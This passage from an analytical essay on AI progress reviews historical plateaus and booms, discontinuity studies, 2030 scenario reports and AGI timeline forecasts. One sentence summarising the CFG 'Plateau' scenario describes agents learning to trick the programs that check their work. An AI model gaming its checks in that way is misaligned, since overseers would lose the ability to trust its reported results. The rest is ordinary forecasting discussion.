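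Haigh also doubts that the winter reached far beyond a few well-known laboratories. Congress limited military research funding in 1973 because of worries about the Pentagon's influence on universities, yet membership of the main American interest group for AI rose from 1,241 that year to 3,500 in 1978. The cuts in Britain didn't last. The computer scientist Roger Needham had largely agreed with Lighthill in 1973, but in 1982 he co-wrote a report that recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

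### The collapse of expert systems

By then companies were excited about expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of rules drawn from interviews with specialists. The computer maker DEC used one called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order needed. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, and start-ups rushed to sell similar software.

Most of their customers couldn't repeat DEC's success. Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, that companies that had bought software to replace experts had to hire new experts to maintain its rules. By 1989, DEC itself had 59 technical staff maintaining rules. Relational databases came to market at about the same time and also began as impressive prototypes of uncertain use, but customers kept buying them, and Oracle grew into one of the world's largest companies.

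Government money shrank too. At the end of 1987 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave up its flagship project to build a self-driving land vehicle. Senator's *Implications for AI Research* points out that such busts hurt research funding as well as commercial investment, even though commercial hopes drive the booms. This is the precedent that should most worry today's developers. So far, though, Anthropic's customers from a year ago have greatly increased their spending, whereas buyers of expert systems gave up after trying them.

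Some capabilities kept improving during the second winter, and DARPA's work on speech recognition went well. The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018, a period that includes the whole winter, and found none equal to more than ten years of progress. Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the series is so smooth that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. Chess programs relied on search and faster computers, so the failure of expert systems barely affected them. Researchers also kept developing neural networks, under names such as "machine learning", and these networks later became the basis of current AI. Nobody knows how much sooner that would have happened with more money.

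### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Rivalry between states had helped inflate the boom. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, which would use many processors at once to reason by formal logic. The project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993).

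The reaction abroad was larger than the project itself. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had helped invent expert systems, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. The US government expanded military AI research in 1983, Britain launched a programme called Alvey, and European countries set up a joint programme called ESPRIT.

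The Japanese engineers did build working machines. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the enormous gains they had shown from running processors in parallel. But the project led to no successful products. A 1992 New York Times article, cited by Watkins, listed the training of hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers among its benefits. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that the aim was basic research, not commercial advantage. That defence is fair, but it makes the foreign alarm look even more mistaken.

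The rival governments mostly backed the same approach, based on logic and hand-written rules, and gave little attention to neural networks, so racing sped up work on a method with limited prospects. The same could happen today if language models have a ceiling, because nearly all the leading American and Chinese developers depend on them. But governments now matter less as a source of money. The four largest data-centre builders spend the inflation-adjusted cost of the whole Fifth Generation project in less than half a day.

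### How chips outlasted one of their methods

Specialised AI computers, including the Japanese ones, also lost out because ordinary microprocessors improved so quickly. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had explained in 1974 how this could continue. If engineers shrink a transistor by a factor k in every dimension and lower its voltage by the same factor, it switches k times as fast and uses 1/k² as much power. Since k² as many transistors fit in the same area, the chip produces no more heat than before. With k at 1.4, each generation of chips had twice as many transistors running 40% faster.

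This method stopped working around 2005. Transistors leak more current as their operating voltage falls, so engineers could no longer lower it much. If they had kept shrinking and speeding up transistors at a fixed voltage, each one would have used the same power, and doubling their number would have doubled the heat. The clock speed of Intel's processors had risen 63-fold, from about 60 megahertz in 1993 to 3,800 in 2004. Twenty years later, its fastest desktop chip reached about 6,200 megahertz, only 1.6 times as much.

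Clock speeds plateaued, but transistors kept shrinking, so more of them fit on each chip, and designers used them to do more calculations at once. Nvidia's K20X chip of 2012 could do about 4 trillion calculations a second, and its H100 of 2022 about 1,000 trillion. Part of that 250-fold gain came from using less precise numbers, which neural networks tolerate well.

The new method did little for programs whose steps have to run one after another. Something similar may be happening in AI. When gains from larger pretraining runs seemed to fade in 2024, reinforcement learning took over, but it works best on tasks that a program can check. Other kinds of work can fall behind even while AI improves on average.

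Long-distance communication is an even longer example of one method replacing another, as engineers moved from telegraph wires to optical fibre between 1840 and 2015. AI Impacts multiplied the amount of data a line could carry by the distance it could carry it, and found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress in that period.

### Why an S-curve is hard to see in time

A single method often follows an S-curve, growing rapidly at first and then slowly approaching a ceiling. In the simplest version, the growth rate is r(1 − y/K), where y is the current level, K is the ceiling and r is the initial growth rate. While y is small compared with K, growth is almost exponential. The table compares two methods that start at 1 and initially double every year.

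| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Growth in the past year, with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 1.97 times |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 1.89 times |
| 9 | 512 | 339 | 1.66 times |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1.49 times |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 1.20 times |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 1.03 times |

If measurements can be wrong by a factor of two, as METR's time horizons can, the levels don't clearly differ until year 10, when the second method is already halfway to its ceiling. The yearly growth rate shows the slowdown earlier, but by year 7 it has fallen by only about 6%, and estimates of how fast AI is improving differ by much more than that.

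It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat a real slowdown in one method as permanent. The slowdown may end within a year or two if another method is ready to replace it. A replacement can also fail, as a possible successor to airliners did. Chips and communications can make successful replacement look more reliable than it is, because people tend to collect long records for technologies that kept improving.

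### Airliners and nuclear power

The Douglas DC-3 carried passengers at about 200 miles per hour in 1936, and the Boeing 707 at almost 600 in 1958. Today's airliners are no faster. Concorde flew at more than twice the speed of sound from 1976, but drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, and Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary jet. The United States also banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise, which ruled out many routes that might have been profitable. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the last retired in 2003. President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban in 2025.

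The record for flight speed began to rise more quickly at about the time airliners stopped getting faster. According to AI Impacts, the record rose by 16 miles per hour each year before 1956 and by 129 miles per hour each year after that. Armed forces were willing to pay for more speed, but passengers weren't. After 1958, airlines improved mainly in cost and safety. AI could split in the same way if laboratories kept building more capable models for their own research while customers preferred cheaper ones that were good enough.

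Nuclear power shows how much a plateau can depend on the country. American utilities cancelled more than 100 planned reactors, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 increased opposition, but orders for new reactors had already collapsed. France, with similar technology, raised the nuclear share of its electricity from about 8% in 1974 to 75% in 1990.

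Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, found that construction costs rose severalfold in the United States but fell in South Korea, though the Korean figures came from the industry. China went from three working reactors in 2000 to more than 55 by 2025, but world nuclear output was about the same in 2024 as in 2006 because reactors closed elsewhere. Similarly, if American voters keep blocking data centres, AI companies may build more abroad, but total growth could still slow.

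### How often technologies jump

These cases are hand-picked, so they can't show how common plateaus or accelerations are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) is a more systematic attempt to study sudden leaps. It measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. If a quantity has been growing by two units a year and then rises by 200 over five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which counts as a 95-year jump.

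The researchers studied 38 trends and found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of them. Ten events produced jumps of over a century that stood out clearly from the earlier trend. They include the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Aeroplanes had been improving gradually, but they couldn't compete with ships on that route until their range reached about 1,600 miles. By then they were several times as fast as ships.

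These counts are too high to apply to technology in general. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the team deliberately looked for sudden progress, starting with about 90 suggested jumps and choosing among them without a formal procedure. A separate analysis, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, avoids this problem by taking 50 technologies from a general list on Wikipedia. It finds a big jump in 12 of them and estimates that about 10% of technologies have one that would meet the strictest standard. These results are only a rough guide because they rest mainly on one person's reading of encyclopedia articles.

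A ten-year threshold is also a poor fit for AI because AI already improves quickly. At 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a new model would have to score about 150 points above the last one to count as a jump, while the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra was 40 points. Progress could speed up enormously without any model meeting the threshold.

Changes in the rate of progress are more relevant. Grace counted sharp changes in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987, and rose by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. An AI model that performs well above the trend is therefore some reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

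But a leap can also come just before a long plateau. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Its owners never filled its holds, and about 40 years passed before anyone built a larger one. The size of British warships had been following a nearly hyperbolic curve, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Grace suggests that shipbuilders ran into some constraint that wasn't visible in the earlier data.

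### Technologies that did not do their own research

Ships and reactors could not do the research that improved them. The Wikipedia-based analysis acknowledges that its estimates may hold only while people do the research. If AI takes over that work, the research effort behind each improvement could grow as AI improves.

Chips come closest to a precedent, because engineers have long used computers to design them, but this didn't make progress accelerate. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up the usual doubling of transistor numbers took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Computers did the calculations and checked the designs, but people still decided what to try, and new factories took years to build. The precedent applies to AI as long as it remains this kind of tool, but it would apply much less to systems that chose and ran their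 own experiments.

Such systems could shorten the wait for a new method when progress from an old one slows. They could also make an economic plateau like Concorde's less likely, because better algorithms lower the cost of a given capability, whereas research could not remove the drag on a supersonic airliner. A plateau like nuclear power's is harder to rule out, because automated researchers would still need chips and electricity, and towns could still refuse to approve data centres. The systems could get around such opposition only by continuing to find improvements that worked on the chips companies already had.

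## Forecasts, expert surveys and scenario studies

No earlier technology took over the research that improved it, so any estimate of when AGI will arrive depends partly on judgement. Surveys and forecasting platforms collect people's probabilities and dates, while mathematical models calculate a date from stated assumptions. Scenario studies describe several possible futures, usually without estimating how likely each one is. Unlike the other methods, they aren't meant to show what will probably happen, although news reports often treat them as predictions.

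### Scenarios for 2030

In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. In it, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and a larger OECD expert group reviewed the scenarios. The paper uses evidence up to October 2025.

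The specialists mostly expected abilities matching the slower or the continuing path, but they had little confidence in their predictions. Some thought AI could surpass people by 2030, others doubted that it would do so for decades, and some thought progress might stop. Hobbs and colleagues kept all four paths and gave none a probability. They call a path plausible if the evidence can't rule it out, which is a lenient standard. The stalled path meets it because gains from larger models might fade and reasoning might not spread beyond mathematics and code, although Hobbs and colleagues think some further innovation is likely.

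They put numbers on each path by extending METR's time horizon from its 2025 level.

| Path | Assumption | Software task AI completes half the time, mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | The horizon doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Continues | The doubling time stays the same | 24 days |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month |

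The figures fit the assumptions only if a day means 24 hours of work, so the slower path reaches about 48 hours in 2030. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in the month the study came out, and GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours in September. AI has therefore far exceeded the stalled path's 2030 level and nearly reached the slower path's, almost four years early. A plateau could still begin at a higher level, and Hobbs and colleagues mention that rapid progress could continue until 2027 and then halt.

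Like the accelerating case in growth models, the accelerating path can't continue for long. If its first doubling took seven months, an infinite number of doublings would fit into 70 months.

Hobbs and colleagues also score AI on nine abilities, with 5 as human level. If progress continues at the 2025 pace, most cognitive abilities would reach 4 by 2030 and social and physical skills would reach 3, which they consider an advanced intermediate stage and not AGI. The cognitive abilities would reach 5 only if progress accelerates.

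The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) includes no scenario in which AI capability plateaus at today's level. It combines six uncertainties, including capability, security and the effect on jobs, into five scenarios. It scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5, and even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of 2026.

The two slow scenarios reach the same capability for different reasons. In *Slow Burn*, progress slows after 2028 because developers run short of compute and suitable data and reach the limits of current designs. In *Open Frontier*, a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. In both middle scenarios, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks by about 2030, but people stay closely involved in one and many lose their jobs in the other. In *Take-Off*, the best systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive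 tasks from 2029. The authors did not assess how likely each scenario is and assumed no new action by the UK government, so that departments could test their own policies against each future.

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes five scenarios with two endings each. CFG finished the scenarios in April 2025, early enough that they can now be compared with events. It began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research as a whole at least three times as fast. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. CFG discarded the combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest.

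In *Plateau*, good training data runs short, agents learn to trick the programs that check their work, investors lose interest, and progress has largely stopped by late 2026. In reality, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was still rising at its usual rate then, and the four largest builders had increased their quarterly spending by 84% in a year. In *Big AI*, Chinese companies are more than a year behind by early 2027, about twice the lag that testers measured in 2026.

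*Diplomacy* comes closer to what happened. In that scenario, tests of an American model reveal hidden risks in 2026, and developers pause. But the real pauses involved one company at a time and mostly lasted weeks, and the US–China talks have not produced the joint controls the scenario describes. CFG didn't offer any of these scenarios as predictions, but the mismatches show which assumptions are out of date.

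| Study | Technical barriers | Investment | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues | Explain most of the difference between the paths | Usually follows technical results, though a collapse alone could stall progress | Policy could slow or speed up progress, with no particular event described |
| Government Office for Science | Limits of data and design help slow progress in *Slow Burn* | Markets fall in 2028 in both slow scenarios | Conflict cuts the chip supply in *Open Frontier*; the US and China race in *Take-Off* |
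| CFG | Scarce data and unreliable agents cause *Plateau* | Funding dries up in *Plateau*; a few rich companies dominate *Big AI* | Incidents lead to cooperation in *Diplomacy* |

CFG treated a recession, a chip shortage and a conflict over Taiwan as background causes that might change the answers to its nine questions. This kept the number of scenarios manageable, but it made a funding crisis and a technical ceiling look alike, because either can prevent automated research. Their effects after 2030 could be very different, since investors may return within a few years, while a missing method could take decades to find.

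CFG also excluded any US–China arms race that begins before AI can automate AI research, reasoning that governments wouldn't make AI a high enough priority. That looks too strict, because governments can race when they expect a capability that nobody has yet.

### The dates that surveys and platforms give

AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers in 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace and colleagues. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters, who have strong records on shorter-term questions. Its figures below come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The website Metaculus combines forecasts that anyone can submit. Its figures come from its question list of 26 July 2026.

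| Source | What must exist | Who answered | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2,778 AI researchers, some for each question | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply | The same survey | 2116 |
| FRI, April to May 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Expert panel | 2050, if before 2100 |
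| FRI, April to May 2026 | The same | Superforecasters | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI that passes a set of tests | About 1,800 forecasters | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI that passes harder tests, including a robotics task | About 1,900 forecasters | October 2032 |

The two dates from the AI Impacts survey are 69 years apart, even though occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, so much of the gap seems to come from how people react to the words "task" and "occupation". Sarma and colleagues also report that asking about the same definition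 in different ways can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

FRI's dates are conditional, so they need adjusting before they are compared with the others. The median panel member saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median date of 2050 assumes that this happens. The panel's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 40% (half of 80%), and its unconditional median is later than 2050.

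Metaculus questions need conditions that somebody can check. For the weaker milestone, one system has to pass a conversation test, a set of language puzzles and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game. The stronger milestone includes assembling a model car. A system could meet all these conditions and still be worse than professionals at many jobs. Sarma and colleagues think the need for checkable conditions leads to earlier dates on forecasting platforms than in surveys.

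Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by scoring AI against a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released 29 months later, scored 57%. At that rate, the score would reach 100% in early 2029. But the remaining points include long-term memory, where the models were especially weak, so past gains in other areas are a poor guide to how quickly developers can close the gap.

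An older criticism of AGI forecasts is that the predicted date keeps receding. Sarma and colleagues cite research by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who found in a small dataset that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they make the forecast. AI Impacts' median of 2047 was 24 years away in 2023, and FRI's expert median of 2050 was 24 years away in 2026. The definitions and samples differ, so this could be a coincidence. Metaculus doesn't fit the pattern, because its median for AGI has moved decades closer since 2020.

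### Dates from a model

The AI Futures Project, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes the best-known explicit forecasts. It released the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's contributors, summarises the plot: agents improve gradually until 2027, then speed up AI research so much that AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The essay's subtitle, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", was a warning against taking the year in the title too literally.

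The project's later model estimates when AI will become an "automated coder", meaning that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The model projects how fast effective compute will grow and uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much of it an automated coder would need. It then adds the feedback from AI research that growth models describe.

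| Forecast | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| Model's central date, December 2025 | May 2031 |
| Kokotajlo's own median before the next update | Late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's own median, spring 2026 | Mid-2028 |

The first date comes from *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), a Japanese trade article that also gives July 2034 for superintelligence. The other two come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo's own dates are earlier than the model's because he also uses judgement about what the model leaves out.

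The Japanese article attributes the move from 2027 to 2031 mainly to shortages of power, chips and data centres. The developers give a different main reason in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which is the better guide to their own model. They had lowered their estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can automate all coding, and this accounted for a significant part of a three-to-five-year delay.

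The model's dates are less certain than their precision suggests, because they depend heavily on the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon can take less effective compute than the last. When a user set every doubling to be equally hard, the forecast date for an automated coder moved to 2042, about 11 years after the central date. METR's data are not yet enough to show which assumption is right.

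The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which covers uplift and revenue, moved the AI Futures Project's forecast dates slightly earlier. The project said it was somewhat more confident in these dates because it had improved its model and evidence.

That update came before METR's November findings on Anthropic. Those findings should move the dates earlier only if research has sped up more than the model already assumed. For example, if reaching an automated coder would take 18 months at the old pace, doubling the pace would cut that to nine months, but a forecaster who had already expected the doubling should keep the same dates.

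### Multiplying the steps

A model made of many steps can also produce a very low probability. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an entry in an essay contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, the latter then at OpenAI, listed ten necessary steps, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities.

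| Step by 2043 | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns skills faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
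| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| A pandemic doesn't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

The method is valid because the chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. But the method gives too low an answer when people estimate the chances of later steps without fully imagining that the earlier ones have succeeded.

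Ten independent steps with a 70% chance each have only a 3% chance of all succeeding. If one underlying cause decides all ten, that chance is 70%. The steps towards AGI are somewhere between these extremes. For example, if AI learned faster than people, it could help engineers design cheaper chips and better robots, and companies would have more reason to build factories for it.

A list of steps can also leave out alternatives. If two independent approaches to fast learning each had a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 64%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered both errors and thought they had avoided them. They adjusted their estimates for some steps to account for the success of earlier ones, and they raised their estimates of the risks of war and regulation because AGI would frighten people.

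Their running-cost estimate now looks too pessimistic. They thought a human-level system might need about as much computation as a brain, which they put at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, with a wide margin of error. Even the lower figure would take about 100,000 H200 chips running at full speed. Developers use far fewer chips to run one copy of a current model, yet the best models can finish some tasks that take people a working week. These models aren't AGI, so the comparison doesn't settle what AGI would cost to run.

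If the chance of meeting the cost target were 60%, the final estimate would be 1.5%. Also raising the probabilities for fast learning to 70%, robots to 85% and chip production to 70% would bring it to about 6%, 14 times the original estimate. These changes are only illustrations, but none of them seems extreme.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' demanding definition of AGI lowers their estimate even more. AGI that only does cognitive work, and may be expensive and scarce, doesn't need their steps for cost, robots and mass production. Without those three steps, their numbers give about 9% instead of 0.4%. They also expected "stunning advancements in AI" by 2043, so their 0.4% is not a forecast that progress will level off.

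### How earlier forecasts turned out

Many forecasts have moved to much earlier dates. Metaculus' median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. AI Impacts' median for machines that do every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. These revisions show that forecasters were surprised, but no one can prove the old dates wrong until AGI arrives or those dates pass without it.

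Progress has already outpaced some narrower forecasts. Cotra expected a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and GPT-6 Astra passed that in September. FRI has reported that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

A question about mathematics may provide another test. In 2025 FRI asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these problems, each with a $1 million prize. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and another quarter gave at most 30%. In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, and FRI would have to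 decide whether work with a human partner counts.

Forecasters often grade such answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better. If the proof counts, an answer of 81% scores 0.04 and an answer of 30% scores 0.49. But one result can't show which experts are better at forecasting AGI, because a person could be right about mathematics and wrong about the rest of cognitive work.

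*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written around the start of 2025, included a slow scenario. It assumed that AI would struggle with problems that take people more than a few hours, and that by 2035 it would only double the speed of AI researchers' work. METR's results for Astra already contradict the first assumption. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI had made the company's research about 1.7 times as fast by late 2026.

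The AI Futures Project graded the predictions *AI 2027* made for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones was roughly 65% as fast as predicted. In January 2026 Kokotajlo said things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). The scenario had put human-level AI about 26 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would arrive after 40 months, in August 2028.

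Later evidence fits the scenario better. In *AI 2027*, AI doubles the leading company's rate of algorithmic progress in late 2026 and triples it in January 2027. Cotra estimated a two- to threefold speedup at Anthropic in November 2026 and attributed all of it to AI. The scenario's pace of AI research therefore no longer looks clearly too fast, but its prediction of superintelligence by early 2028 is still untested.

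Kokotajlo's earlier record is one reason people took the scenario seriously. Astral Codex Ten describes his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* as a basically reasonable history of the following four years. US chip controls and AI's success at the board game Diplomacy both came in 2022, earlier than he predicted, and he expected a wave of AI propaganda that didn't appear. The essay's success is also weaker evidence of skill than it looks. Many other people made forecasts in 2021, and most of the bad ones have been forgotten, while Kokotajlo became well known partly because his did well.

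Forecasters have tended to underestimate progress on work that a program can check, such as mathematics and well-specified coding, but *AI 2027* overestimated how quickly such progress would speed up a whole research programme. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist quoted by HotNews.ro, said in January that many people had pushed back their forecasts over the previous year as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were.

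Forecasters also react strongly to evidence from the latest few months. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved more than a year earlier in one quarter. In the discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, another forecaster moved his forecast later after checking his numbers and remarked that his views weren't very stable. Changing a forecast when evidence arrives is sensible, but revisions this large show that a forecast of "mid-2028" can't be treated as accurate to within a few months.

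Sarma and colleagues find the shift towards earlier dates more convincing because it appears across independent methods, but the methods aren't fully independent. The OECD extended METR's time horizons, the UK government used them as one of its sources, and the AI Futures Project built its original model on them. Forecasters also read one another's work. If time horizons exaggerate progress on ordinary work, all these forecasts could be wrong in the same direction.

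### Governments, and the chance of a plateau

The largest errors so far concern technical progress, partly because most forecasts have covered little else, but forecasters handle government action worst. They can extend trends in compute, spending and test scores, but have no comparable trend for a war over Taiwan or a law that limits training. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed technical specialists, and the UK government deliberately left out its own policies. Survey respondents account for all political risks in a single date, so nobody can tell whether two of them disagree about AI or about war.

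Allyn-Feuer and Sanders usefully give separate estimates for regulation and war. These are guesses, but readers can substitute their own. A credible forecast of rapid progress may lead governments to adopt rules that slow it.

None of these studies gives a probability that capability will stop improving. The 20% chance of no recognised AGI before 2100 in FRI's survey also covers slow but continuing progress, a ban, a catastrophe and disagreement about the definition. FRI came closer in 2025, when it asked experts to divide their probability among slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. They gave about 28% to the slow scenario, in which AI still improves and becomes a capable assistant.

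Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps could underestimate the chance of a plateau. Suppose there is a 30% chance that current methods reach a ceiling, a 50% chance that investors then withdraw and a 30% chance that researchers find no replacement for years. The product is 4.5%. But these setbacks reinforce one another. If that raised the second and third probabilities to 90% and 60%, the chance of a plateau would be about 16%.
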